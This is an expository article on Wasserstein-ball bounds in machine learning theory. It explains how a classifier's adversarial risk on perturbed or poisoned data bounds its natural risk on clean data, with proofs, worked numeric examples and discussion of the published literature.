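# Wasserstein-ball bounds on risk: how natural risk and adversarial risk are related when data are perturbed

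## What are natural risk, adversarial risk and a Wasserstein ball?

Wasserstein-ball bounds on risk are machine-learning theorems that limit a classifier's risk on unmeasured data, given its risk on measured data. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph. Its risk is its average loss, where loss is a score for how wrong an answer is. The bounds apply when the two data distributions lie within a stated Wasserstein distance of each other. That distance measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

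People who need such a bound usually can't trust their data. Suppose a company trains a classifier on pictures scraped from public websites. Someone may have altered those pictures beforehand, by amounts too small to see, so that a classifier trained on them fails on ordinary pictures. The company has only these possibly altered pictures, but it wants a guarantee about how well the classifier will work on ordinary ones.

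Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that a company with only altered data can still have an upper bound on its classifier's average loss on the original data. The proof assumes that nobody moved any input by more than a known amount. If an imaginary second attacker moves each altered input again, by up to the same amount, to wherever the classifier does worst, the average loss will be at least as large as it was on the original data. The company can try to estimate this bound without seeing the originals. If it assumes too small an amount of movement, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it assumes too large an amount, the bound may be too large to be useful.

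### Loss and risk

Let x be an input, y its correct label, and z = (x, y) an example. The clean distribution D is the unaltered distribution on which the learner wants to perform well. The perturbed distribution D̂ ("D-hat") is the distribution after an attacker or a shift has altered the data. Either can be a finite dataset of n examples, each with weight 1/n.

A loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores the answer of classifier f on x against the label y. The simplest loss counts errors, giving 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) also counts a tie for the top score as an error, a cautious convention. Training algorithms use a smoother surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, because a small change in a classifier's parameters usually leaves the error count unchanged. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct label's lead over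 the others grows. With two labels and a lead of t, it equals log(1 + e^(−t)), which is about 0.31 for a lead of 1 and 0.05 for a lead of 3, although the answer is right both times. A risk measured in cross-entropy is therefore not an error rate, and the meaning of a bound on risk depends on which loss it uses.

Natural risk is the expected loss on unaltered draws:

R_nat(f, D) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

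When the loss counts errors, this is the ordinary error rate. Adversarial risk allows an attacker to interfere with each draw:

R_adv,ε(f, D) = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ with Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Here Δ is a distance between inputs and ε is the farthest the attacker can move each one. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses the worst move for each example separately. Take a classifier that labels a number x "positive" whenever x > 0, and ten examples whose correct label is "positive", nine at x = 3 and one at x = 0.5. Its natural risk, measured as the fraction of errors, is 0. With ε = 1, the attacker can cause an error only on the example at 0.5, so adversarial risk is 0.1. With ε = 3, the attacker can move all ten to 0, which the classifier does not label positive, so adversarial risk is 1. Adversarial risk is never lower than natural risk,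 because the attacker can always leave the inputs unchanged.

For images, Δ is usually either the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any single pixel value. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses the largest pixel change to define poisoning of correctly labelled data. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and the attacker may shift each by at most a fixed amount.

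The formula for adversarial risk keeps the label y fixed while x changes. This assumes, as Tao and colleagues state, that inputs within ε of x should have the same label as x. The assumption is sensible for changes too small to see but false for large ones, since enough editing turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of adversarial risk. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) compared versions in which the attacker moves single points, applies a fixed map, moves points at random, or replaces the whole distribution. They also found that the formula above can be undefined, because for some strange decision regions (the sets of inputs that receive a given label) the set of inputs within ε of the region has no well-defined probability. In ordinary Euclidean space, this problem does not arise if one uses Lebesgue measure,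 the standard notion of volume, and decision regions that have a volume in that sense, as those of neural networks do.

### Transport plans and Wasserstein distance

Adversarial risk describes what happens to single points. Measuring how far a whole dataset has shifted requires a distance between distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) use the common picture of each distribution as a pile of sand and a transport plan as an instruction for reshaping one pile into the other. For every origin, the plan specifies what share of the sand there goes to each destination. Formally, the plan is a joint distribution γ over pairs (z, z′) in which the origins z are distributed as D and the destinations z′ as D′.

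Moving sand has a cost. Since the attacks in question leave labels alone, the usual choice is the label-preserving cost:

c(z, z′) = Δ(x, x′) if y = y′, and ∞ if y ≠ y′.

There are normally many plans between two distributions, and the Wasserstein distance of order p takes the cheapest:

W_p(D, D′) = ( min over plans γ of E_γ[ c(z, z′)^p ] )^(1/p), for 1 ≤ p < ∞.

For p = ∞, the longest distance that any mass travels replaces the average, and W_∞(D, D′) is the smallest value of that distance over all plans. (Moves with total probability zero don't count, and both minima become infima, or greatest lower bounds, where no plan attains them.) W_p approaches W_∞ as p grows. As Pydi and Jog point out, the definition implies that W_∞ is at most ε exactly when some plan turns one distribution into the other without moving any mass farther than ε, so W_∞ suits an attacker who has a separate budget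 for each image.

The label-preserving cost makes the distance infinite for every p whenever D and D̂ have different class proportions. For example, if cats make up 50% of D and 51% of D̂, every plan has to turn some dogs into cats. Le and colleagues' definition allows infinite values.

### One point in a hundred

Take 100 examples with the same label, any two of them at least 1,000 apart, each with weight 0.01. Someone moves one of them by 10. The mass at the new spot must have come from somewhere, and the nearest candidate is the old spot, 10 away. The other 99 examples can stay where they are for free. So no cheaper plan exists, whatever p is, and the distances are

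W_1 = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1

W_2 = √(0.01 × 10²) = 1

W_∞ = 10.

The alteration is the same in all three lines, but the largest result is 100 times the smallest. W_1 averages the distances moved, so one long move among 100 examples adds little. W_2 squares the distances before averaging, which gives the long move more weight. W_∞ is the length of the longest move, regardless of how much mass makes it. If all 100 examples had moved by 10, W_1 and W_2 would rise to 10 and W_∞ would stay at 10.

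The condition that no better plan exists matters because a different plan can give a smaller distance. Put the 100 examples in a row at the whole-number positions from 0 to 99, and move the one at 90 to 100. The result is the same as if the ten examples from 90 to 99 had each moved one step to the right. A distribution doesn't identify individual examples, so the short steps are a valid plan. W_1 stays at 0.1, but W_2 drops to √0.1, about 0.32, and W_∞ drops to 1.

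Now suppose that the example at 90 is a cat and the other 99 are dogs. The distance between a dog and a cat is infinite, so the short steps are no longer possible and the Wasserstein distances return to 0.1, 1 and 10. In general, an attacker's actual moves are one of many possible transport plans, so they give only an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance.

### Balls, and why the order matters

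A Wasserstein ball of order p and radius ε around a centre P is the set of all distributions Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε. The worst-case risk of a classifier is its largest natural risk anywhere in the ball:

R_p(f, ε) = max R_nat(f, Q) over all Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε.

Again, if no distribution in the ball attains the maximum, we use the supremum instead. The notation omits the ball's centre, so we must state it each time. Most of the theory comes from distributionally robust optimization, the study of decisions that work well under every distribution in some set. Researchers in that field call the ball an "ambiguity set" or "uncertainty set", and worst-case risk "DR risk" or "WDRO risk".

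Suppose again that one of the 100 scattered examples is moved by 10. At radius 1, the altered dataset lies well inside the ball of order 1 around the original, on the edge of the ball of order 2, and far outside the ball of order ∞. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann use Jensen's inequality, a standard fact about averages of curved functions, to show that in general W_p never falls as p rises. So when two balls have the same centre and radius, the ball of lower order contains the ball of higher order.

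A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, which gives

R_1(f, ε) ≥ R_2(f, ε) ≥ R_∞(f, ε).

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) states this for every pair of orders. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2018) had already compared the finite orders with order ∞, where worst-case risk equals adversarial risk.

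An example shows how much difference the order makes. Suppose a classifier labels all 100 examples in a dataset correctly, and each example is exactly 10 away from the nearest input it would get wrong. The attacker's ball around this dataset has a radius of 1.

| Order of the ball | What the attacker can afford at radius 1 | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ten examples moved by 10 | 10% |
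| 2 | one example moved by 10 | 1% |
| ∞ | every example moved by 1 | 0% |

For finite p, the worst-case error rate here is (1/10)^p. An attacker under a finite order can concentrate the budget on some of the points, whereas an attacker under W_∞ has to spread it evenly and causes no errors. Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, describe the same advantage for images, where the attacker slightly perturbs those near the decision boundary and saves the rest of the budget for those farther away. A guarantee at a finite order is therefore stronger than one at order ∞ with the same radius, and harder to obtain.

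Bai and colleagues write r for the exponent of the norm inside Δ, which is easy to confuse with p. The exponent r governs how an attacker may distribute changes over the pixels of one image, while the order p governs how the attacker may distribute changes over the images. One can choose r and p independently.

### Two places to put the centre

A ball around the clean distribution D contains the distributions that an attacker may substitute for the clean test data after the classifier has been trained. Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows both the network and the data distribution perfectly. The worst-case risk around D is then the highest risk such an attacker can cause.

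A Wasserstein ball around the perturbed distribution D̂ describes where the clean distribution D may lie. In the game that Tao and colleagues set out, the attacker acts before training, shifting some of the inputs in a clean dataset by up to ε and leaving the labels correct. The learner trains on the perturbed data, and its natural risk is then measured on D. The learner never sees D, so it cannot draw a ball around it. But Wasserstein distance is symmetric, so if D̂ lies within ε of D, a ball around D̂ with a radius of at least ε contains D.

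The two balls overlap but are not identical. Some distributions in the ball around D̂ can lie as far as 2ε from D, because they combine the attacker's change with a second change of the same size in the same direction. The learner has to account for these distributions too, although they are not the clean data, and its risk on the worst of them may be much higher than its risk on D.

In practice the ball is centred on a finite sample, which lies some distance from the data distribution D. Staib and Jegelka account for this distance by adding radii. If D lies within ε₁ of the training sample, then by the triangle inequality a ball of radius ε₁ + ε₂ around the sample contains every distribution within ε₂ of D.

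The difference in timing also separates two older fields. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) assigns changes that come after the decision to distributionally robust optimization, and changes that come before it to robust statistics. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) makes the same distinction. According to Blanchet and colleagues, someone who must decide before the shift should prepare for the worst distribution in the ball. Someone who decides after the contamination acts after the attacker, who had to anticipate the learner's method. That learner can be optimistic and fit the model to a plausible clean dataset near the contaminated one.

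The bound of Tao and colleagues combines features of these settings. The data are perturbed before training, as in robust statistics, but the learner prepares for the worst distribution in the ball. An optimistic learner, which picks one candidate for the clean distribution, has no guarantee if it chooses wrongly. The worst-case risk is an upper bound for every candidate within the radius, including the true one, but it is larger than the clean risk, sometimes much larger.

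## Why does adversarial risk equal the worst natural risk over a ball of distributions?

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, and nobody can measure a classifier's risk on each of them. For order ∞ nobody has to, because the worst-case risk over the ball equals adversarial risk:

R_adv,ε(f, D) = max R_nat(f, Q) over all Q with W_∞(D, Q) ≤ ε.

The attacker in adversarial risk moves individual points, while the attacker in the worst natural risk replaces the whole distribution. The ball here is centred at D, but the proof works for any centre, including the perturbed distribution D̂.

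### Sending every input to its worst nearby point

The proof consists of two inequalities. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, obtained the first from a map T that sends each example (x, y) to (x*, y), where x* is the point within ε of x at which the loss is largest. Draw an example from D, apply T, and let D* be the distribution of the result. Then

R_nat(f, D*) = E_D[ ℓ(f(x*), y) ] = E_D[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ with Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε ] = R_adv,ε(f, D).

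So the adversarial risk on D is the natural risk on another distribution, D*. The map T is a transport plan from D to D*. It moves no input farther than ε and changes no label, so W_∞(D, D*) ≤ ε. Since D* lies in the ball, the worst natural risk over the ball is at least R_nat(f, D*), which equals the adversarial risk on D.

The earlier classifier answers "positive" for x > 0, and the dataset has nine positive examples at x = 3 and one at x = 0.5. With ε = 1, T moves the example at 0.5 to 0, where it is misclassified, and can leave the others in place. The natural risk on the new dataset is 0.1, the same as the adversarial risk on the original dataset.

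### Why no distribution in the ball is worse

For the second inequality, let Q be any distribution in the ball. Some transport plan turns D into Q without moving any mass farther than ε, apart from moves with total probability zero. Draw an origin (x, y) and a destination (x′, y) from this plan. The label is the same at both ends, because changing it would cost an infinite distance. The destination x′ lies within ε of x, so it is one of the points that the attacker of single points could have chosen, and therefore

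ℓ(f(x′), y) ≤ max ℓ(f(x″), y) over all x″ with Δ(x, x″) ≤ ε.

We now average both sides over the plan. The left side becomes R_nat(f, Q) because the destinations have distribution Q, and the right side becomes R_adv,ε(f, D) because the origins have distribution D. So no distribution in the ball has a natural risk above the adversarial risk.

In an example from Le and colleagues, a share λ of the data is at 0 and the rest is at 3ε, all with the same label, and the classifier errs only at the point ε. Mass at 0 can just reach that point, but mass at 3ε would have to move 2ε, which exceeds the limit. So no distribution in the ball can have more than λ of its mass at ε, and both the worst-case risk and the adversarial risk are λ.

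The proof needs a plan that moves no mass farther than ε. Because W_∞ is an infimum over plans, W_∞(D, Q) ≤ ε directly guarantees only that, for every δ > 0, some plan moves no mass farther than ε + δ. Pydi and Jog (2019) prove in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* that the required plan exists. For every n, they take a plan that moves no mass as far as ε + 1/n. These plans all keep nearly all their mass inside a common compact region, so by Prokhorov's theorem a subsequence converges to a plan, which moves no mass farther than ε. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites a general theorem that some plan always attains the infimum in W_∞.

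The second inequality is enough for a guarantee, because it makes adversarial risk an upper bound on the natural risk under every distribution in the ball. The first inequality shows that the bound is tight. Someone who knows only the centre, the radius and the classifier can't replace this bound with a smaller number, because D* might be the true distribution.

### What the loss has to satisfy

The map T requires a worst point within reach, which doesn't always exist. Suppose the loss equals x for inputs between 0 and 1 but drops to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. An attacker who starts at 0 with ε = 1 can push the loss arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. The equality still holds if "max" means the supremum on both sides, even though no single distribution attains the supremum. For any small δ > 0, we can send each input to a reachable point whose loss is within δ of the supremum. The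 resulting distribution lies in the ball, and its natural risk is within δ of the adversarial risk.

Pydi and Jog, in their 2022 comparison of definitions, prove that a worst distribution exists when the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that the loss at a point is never lower than the values it approaches nearby. The cross-entropy of an ordinary neural network meets this condition because it is continuous in the input. A worst distribution also exists when the loss counts errors. That loss is always 0 or 1, so if its supremum is 1, some point within reach must have a loss of 1.

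The map T must also be measurable, which means that the probability of landing in any ordinary region is well defined. This is automatic for a finite dataset. When the data are continuous, we choose T's output separately for each of uncountably many inputs, and careless choices can produce a map that isn't measurable.

Pydi and Jog construct a decision region for which adversarial risk is undefined. They use the known fact that some Borel sets in a square have a projection onto one side that is not a Borel set. (Borel sets are those built from simple regions in countably many steps.) They bend the square into half a cylinder of radius ε, so that a point on the cylinder's axis is within ε of the bent set exactly when it lies in the projection. So if a classifier errs on the bent set, the inputs that an attacker can exploit do not form a Borel set.

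We can fix this by extending the probability measure to a larger family of sets that includes all such shadows. Measurable selection theorems then give a map that is good enough for the proof. Liu, Jiao and colleagues avoid the problem in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk Under Misspecified Models* (2023). They assume bounded data and a continuous loss and classifier, and show that a measurable worst-point map then exists. Measurability is unlikely to matter for a real image classifier, but Pydi and Jog report that neglecting it has led to incorrect proofs in the literature. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) still addresses it in a footnote before defining adversarial risk.

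### When published definitions disagree

Besides the formula with the maximum inside the average, there are definitions in which the attacker applies a fixed map, moves inputs at random or replaces the whole distribution. These three attackers are easy to rank. A fixed map is a special case of a random move, and every random move within ε produces a distribution in the ball, so

risk under maps ≤ risk under random moves ≤ risk under distributions.

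Randomness doesn't help an attacker who has a separate budget for each point. From a single data point at 0, a random attacker can send half the mass to −1 and half to 1, which no fixed map can do. But the risk after the split is the average of the losses at −1 and 1, so the attacker could do at least as well by sending all the mass to whichever point has the higher loss.

Some authors adopted a fifth definition because it avoids the measurability problem. It counts an input as vulnerable if its distance to the error region is at most ε. This can differ from the first definition when the distance is exactly ε. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" for x > 0, and the only example is at x = −1, with the correct label "negative". With ε = 1, the attacker can move the example as far as 0, which the classifier still labels correctly, so adversarial risk is 0 under the first definition. But the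 distance from −1 to the region x > 0 is exactly 1, so the fifth definition gives a risk of 1. If the inputs have a probability density, the points at distance exactly ε have probability zero, and the two definitions give the same risk.

Pydi and Jog prove agreement with the first definition under these conditions:

| What the attacker chooses | Sufficient condition for agreement |
|---|---|
| A distribution within ε in W_∞ | The loss is a Borel function of the input |
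| A random move for each input | The loss is upper semicontinuous |
| A fixed map | The loss is upper semicontinuous, or it counts errors between two labels and the decision region is a Borel set |
| Any input at distance at most ε from the error region | The loss counts errors between two labels and the inputs have densities |

The condition in the second row and the first condition in the third row guarantee that some attack attains the worst case. For more general losses, maps that come within δ of the supremum are enough to show that the adversarial risk equals the worst natural risk.

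Other disagreements are about what should count as an error. The five definitions all keep the original label after the point moves, so even a perfect classifier can have positive adversarial risk, and the risk can be zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart. "Error-region" risk instead compares the classifier's answer with the correct label at the new point, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial risk. The W_∞ equality applies only to the definitions that keep the original label.

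The equality also depends on how the ball treats labels. Tu and colleagues assign a finite distance, such as 1, to changing a label. The ball can then contain mislabelled data, which adversarial risk does not cover, so the worst-case risk over the ball may be higher than the adversarial risk. Liu and colleagues extend the equality to real-valued labels, where a small change of label would otherwise add little distance. They include only distributions that keep the labels unchanged and shift the inputs for each label value by at most ε.

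### Finite samples and a slightly larger radius

For a dataset of n examples, the equality turns the search over distributions into n separate searches, one around each example. Chu gives a version for finite samples that requires very little of the cost or the loss. For every ρ > 0,

average of the worst losses within ε ≤ R_∞(f, ε) ≤ average of the worst losses within ε + ρ.

The lower bound comes from moving each example to the worst nearby point, or to one that is almost as bad. The upper bound needs only a transport plan that moves no mass farther than ε + ρ. Such a plan exists by the definition of an infimum, without any limiting argument.

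The two ends can be far apart even when ρ is tiny. In the example at −1, the average worst loss is 0 within distance 1 and 1 within any larger radius. The true worst-case risk is 0, because all the mass starts at −1 and no distribution in the ball can have mass above 0. Chu notes that some losses are finite within ε and infinite within every larger radius. When the limiting argument of Pydi and Jog applies, the lower end is the exact value. The upper end is still useful for computing a bound numerically, since rounding the radius up keeps the bound valid and rounding it down may not.

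### Why a shared budget makes the attacker stronger

For finite p, only the first inequality holds. The map T moves every input by at most ε, so D* also lies in the ball of order p, and the worst-case risk over that ball is at least the adversarial risk for the same ε. The second inequality fails because the attacker can move points near the decision boundary by less than ε, which leaves room to move others by more than ε.

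Suppose there are ten positive examples, five at x = 0.5 and five at x = 1.3, with the same classifier and ε = 1. An attacker who can move each example by at most 1 can push the first five to 0 but not the others, so adversarial risk is 0.5. Under order 2, the squared distances may average 1, so they can total 10. Moving all ten examples to 0 gives a total of 5 × 0.25 + 5 × 1.69 = 9.7, which is within the limit. The attacker can therefore cause all ten errors, and the worst-case risk is 1.

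Under order 3 the total allowance is still 10, but moving each far example now uses 1.3³, or about 2.2, of it. After moving the near examples, the attacker can move about 4.27 far ones, for a worst-case risk of 0.93. The number can be fractional because a plan may split an example's mass. At order 10 the worst-case risk is 0.57, and as p grows it approaches the adversarial risk of 0.5. Splitting helps this attacker, but not much on a large dataset. Staib and Jegelka show that for a loss with limited slope, forbidding splitting lowers the worst-case risk by at most the maximum slope times the longest move, divided by n.

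They also saw the convergence in experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks against attackers with an overall budget of 0.1 under orders 2, 3, 4 and 7, and recorded how much of the budget went to each image. The higher the order, the more closely the individual budgets clustered around 0.1. But when they attacked each test image separately, the network with the lowest error was one trained with ordinary adversarial training, using several attack steps per image, rather than one trained against the stronger attacker with an overall budget. They suggest that their algorithm may have missed the worst distribution, or that training against the stronger attacker may have reduced protection against attacks on single points.

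For some losses, R_p is infinite while adversarial risk is finite. An attacker of order p can move a share q of the data by ε/q^(1/p) and stay within the budget. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, as squared error does for a linear model, this adds roughly q × (ε/q^(1/p))² = ε² × q^(1 − 2/p) to the risk. For p = 1 that is ε²/q, which grows without limit as the attacker moves a smaller share of the data farther. For this reason *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes orders below 2. A smaller radius doesn't help, because Chu's bounds imply that for a given finite order the worst-case risk is either finite at every radius or infinite at every radius. Classifiers scored by their error rate never have this problem, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

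### How the idea arose

In optimization, "sample robust" methods similarly protect a decision against small movements of each data point. *Infinity-Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2026) credits Xie with early work on linear programs over W_∞ balls. It says these balls are linked to adversarial perturbations because they set the same limit on how far every point may move.

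In machine learning, Staib and Jegelka used the map to the worst nearby point in a 2017 workshop paper. A year later, Tu and colleagues used it for a different purpose, to bound adversarial risk on new data from performance on a finite training set. Standard learning theory assumes one fixed data distribution, but D* changes with the classifier. They therefore replaced D* with the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball around D. Lee and Raginsky had already developed a theory for that problem.

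Their inequality holds for every p ≥ 1, and they continued with p = 1, which was convenient. But for a given radius, the ball of order 1 is the largest, so their bound also covers attackers much stronger than the one they started with. In 2019, Pydi and Jog stayed with p = ∞ and proved both inequalities in full, with an attacker who may move each input at random.

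## How does adversarial risk on perturbed data bound natural risk on the original data?

A learner who has only perturbed data can put the centre of the Wasserstein ball there. Theorem 1 of Tao and colleagues uses this to turn a quantity measured on D̂ into a guarantee about D. If W_∞(D, D̂) ≤ ε, then for every classifier f

R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv,ε(f, D̂).

Wasserstein distance is symmetric, so the clean distribution is in the ball of radius ε around D̂. The natural risk of f on the clean distribution therefore can't exceed the largest natural risk in that ball, which is R_adv,ε(f, D̂) by the W_∞ equality.

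For a finite dataset, the same argument applies to each point. If the real attacker moved an input from x to x̂, the imaginary second attacker in R_adv,ε(f, D̂) can move it back, because x is within ε of x̂. The worst loss within ε of x̂ is therefore at least the loss at x, and averaging over the examples gives the theorem.

Because the inequality holds for every classifier, it also holds for the one the learner chooses after being misled by the attacker. In Tao and colleagues' two-level formulation, the attacker looks for the D̂ in the ball around D that maximises R_nat(f_D̂, D), where f_D̂ is the classifier with the lowest natural risk on D̂. Solving this exactly for neural networks takes too much computation, so real attackers use shortcuts, but the theorem would hold even against an attacker who solved it. The theorem also holds for any distance Δ between inputs and any kind of classifier.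 An earlier defence by Farokhi, which Tao and colleagues consider the closest to theirs, handled only linear regression.

### How loose the bound can be

An upper bound is not much use if it is always close to 1. The triangle inequality lets us derive a limit on the slack. Any distribution Q within ε of D̂ satisfies

W_∞(D, Q) ≤ W_∞(D, D̂) + W_∞(D̂, Q) ≤ 2ε,

so the ball of radius ε around D̂ fits inside the ball of radius 2ε around D. Taking the worst natural risk over each ball gives

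R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv,ε(f, D̂) ≤ R_adv,2ε(f, D).

When the loss counts errors, the slack is at most the share of clean examples that f labels correctly but would get wrong after being moved by up to 2ε. If f gets 1% of the clean data wrong and another 4% lie within 2ε of an error, the bound is between 1% and 5%, whatever the attacker did. The learner can't calculate the 4% without the clean data, but the inequality shows that the theorem is useful when most clean examples lie more than 2ε from the nearest point that f gets wrong.

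Both ends of this range are possible. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which the labels are +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, whose average equals the label, and many weak features, whose average is the label times a small number η. All features have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With σ = 1/3 and ε = 0.1, the classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature has a natural error rate of 0.13%.

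If the real attacker moves every feature by 0.1 towards the correct label, the data look easier than they are. The imaginary attacker's best response is to move the strong feature back by 0.1, so the bound is also 0.13%. If the real attacker instead moves every feature towards the wrong label, the imaginary attacker continues in the same direction, leaving the strong feature 0.2 from where it started. The bound is then 0.82%, equal to the adversarial risk on D at radius 2ε.

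### What the best classifier on the bound can guarantee

So far f could be any classifier. Now suppose the learner searches a class of classifiers and picks the one with the lowest bound, f̂. For any other classifier g in the class, we can derive

R_nat(f̂, D) ≤ R_adv,ε(f̂, D̂) ≤ R_adv,ε(g, D̂) ≤ R_adv,2ε(g, D).

The left inequality is Theorem 1, the middle one holds because f̂ has the lowest bound in the class, and the right one applies the limit on slack to g. Since g can be any classifier in the class, it can be the one with the lowest 2ε-adversarial risk on the clean data D. So the natural risk of f̂ and its bound are both at most that lowest risk.

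The right-hand side does not depend on D̂, so someone who holds the clean data can calculate a limit on the damage before any attack. If some network in the class has an adversarial error rate of 3% at radius 2ε on D, then no attacker with budget ε can raise this learner's error rate on D above 3%.

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) proves a similar result for finite orders. Its attacker can also replace a fraction of the data outright. When that fraction is zero, the natural risk of f̂ on D exceeds that of g by at most the amount that g's risk could rise within a distance of 2ε from D. For order 1, if g's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, this amount is at most 2Lε. The guarantee depends on whether a good smooth classifier exists, not on whether the learned classifier f̂ is smooth.

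### Guarding against a further attack at test time

Some learners also expect attacks on the test data. They want low adversarial risk on D at some radius ρ, and for this a budget of ε on D̂ is generally too small. By the triangle inequality again, every distribution within ρ of D is within ρ + ε of D̂, which gives

R_adv,ρ(f, D) ≤ R_adv,(ρ+ε)(f, D̂).

When ρ = 0, this is Theorem 1. For ρ = ε, Tao and colleagues (2022) proved it directly by splitting the imaginary attacker's budget of 2ε in half, using ε to undo the poisoning and ε to carry out the test-time attack.

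They also show that, in the Gaussian model, a learner who trains with a budget of only ε can fail. The attacker moves every feature by ε towards the correct label, so the weak features average (η + ε) times the label instead of η times the label. Adversarial training with budget ε cancels the added ε but leaves the original η. The learner therefore ends up with the best linear classifier for the clean data, which is ideal for natural risk but puts some weight on every weak feature. A test-time attacker with budget ε = 2η can reverse all the weak features at once, and if there are at least 3/η² of them and σ is at most 1/3, accuracy under attack drops below 1%.

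A budget of ε + η makes the weak features useless to the learner, which then relies on the strong one. Any smaller budget leaves some weight on the weak features. Since ε = 2η here, the learner needs a budget of 1.5ε rather than the 2ε given by the general rule. A budget of 2ε is always sufficient, but the smallest sufficient budget depends on the data and the attack.

### Two points on a line

A dataset with two examples can illustrate both a case where the theorem helps and one where it doesn't. Let D put half its weight on x = +0.3 with label +, and half on x = −0.3 with label −. The classifier sign(x), which outputs + for x > 0 and − otherwise, makes no errors on D.

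Suppose ε = 0.1 and the attacker moves the clean points inwards from +0.3 and −0.3 to +0.2 and −0.2. The imaginary attacker can then move them to +0.1 and −0.1, but not across zero. So the bound for sign(x) is 0, which equals its natural risk on D. No other attack with this budget could raise the bound, because the two attackers can move a point by at most 2ε = 0.2 in total, and the clean points are 0.3 from the boundary. The same holds for every budget below 0.15.

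Now let ε = 0.5. The attacker can swap the two points, moving the + example to −0.2 and the − example to +0.2. Three simple classifiers then have these risks:

| Classifier | Natural risk on D̂ | Bound: adversarial risk on D̂ at radius 0.5 | Natural risk on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the reverse of sign(x) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| always + | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ordinary training produces the reverse of sign(x), which is perfect on the perturbed data and wrong on all the clean data. Minimising the bound leads to the constant classifier. No classifier has a bound below 1/2, because the imaginary attacker can move either example to 0, and whatever label the classifier gives to 0 is wrong for one of them. This agrees with Pydi and Jog's theorem that, for two equally common classes, the lowest possible adversarial error rate is 1/2 exactly when the W_∞ distance between the classes is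 at most 2ε. Here the perturbed classes are 0.4 apart, and 2ε is 1.

The learner can't tell that sign(x) is the right choice, so it is not a flaw in the bound that sign(x) gets the worst possible score despite being perfect on D. The mirror image of D, with the + example at −0.3 and the − example at +0.3, is only 0.1 from D̂, so it could just as well have been the clean distribution. Any answer a classifier gives at +0.3 or −0.3 is right under one of these two distributions and wrong under the other. Its risks on the two add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The attacker has destroyed the information about which side is which, and no training method can recover it from D̂ and ε alone.

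### When the learner gets the budget wrong

In practice the learner has to guess the attacker's budget, ε. If the guess, δ, is smaller than ε, the ball around D̂ may not contain D, and the proof fails at its first step. In the swapped example, a learner who assumes δ = 0.1 finds that the reverse of sign(x) has an adversarial risk of 0 on D̂, even though its natural risk on D is 1, the maximum possible.

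The bound can also fail when the guess is closer to the truth. For any δ below 0.5, suppose a classifier answers + up to the point δ − 0.2 and − beyond it. The imaginary attacker can't push the + example past that point, so the adversarial risk is at most 1/2, but the classifier gets both clean examples wrong.

Attackers can also exploit an underestimate of their budget on realistic data. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) study poisons that make a dataset linearly separable, so that a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to classify every image correctly. They prove that if an attacker can do this to a given dataset with budget a, then an attacker with budget a + δ can keep the data linearly separable even after every image is moved by up to δ. A learner who defends against perturbations of up to δ can then reach zero adversarial risk by using the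 planted pattern and ignoring the image content.

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Random patterns with a budget of 8/255 of the pixel range were enough for a linear classifier to label all but 37 of the photographs correctly. Zhu and colleagues use this result to explain why, in earlier work, adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 failed against poisons of 16/255.

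They also prove that a poison budget of four times δ is enough, but only if δ is large relative to the number of pixels. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this condition requires a δ of about 0.19, roughly six times the usual 8/255. So the theorem can't explain failures at the small budgets people actually use, although the authors apply it to them.

*Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023), which studies poisons meant to survive adversarial training, assumes that the defender underestimates the poisoner's radius and trains with a smaller one.

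If δ is larger than ε, the guarantee survives but the bound gets looser. The ball around D̂ now contains distributions up to δ + ε from D, so the limit on slack becomes

R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv,δ(f, D̂) ≤ R_adv,(δ+ε)(f, D).

If the learner assumes δ = 0.3 for the mild attack, which moved the points to ±0.2, the imaginary attacker can push both points across zero, so the bound for sign(x) rises from 0 to 1. The lowest achievable bound is 1/2. One classifier that reaches it answers + when x ≥ −0.1 and makes no errors on D. Another always answers + and gets half of D wrong. Their bounds are equal, so the learner has no reason to prefer the better one. With the right budget of 0.1, sign(x) achieves the lowest possible bound of 0, and any classifier with a bound of 0 makes no errors on D.

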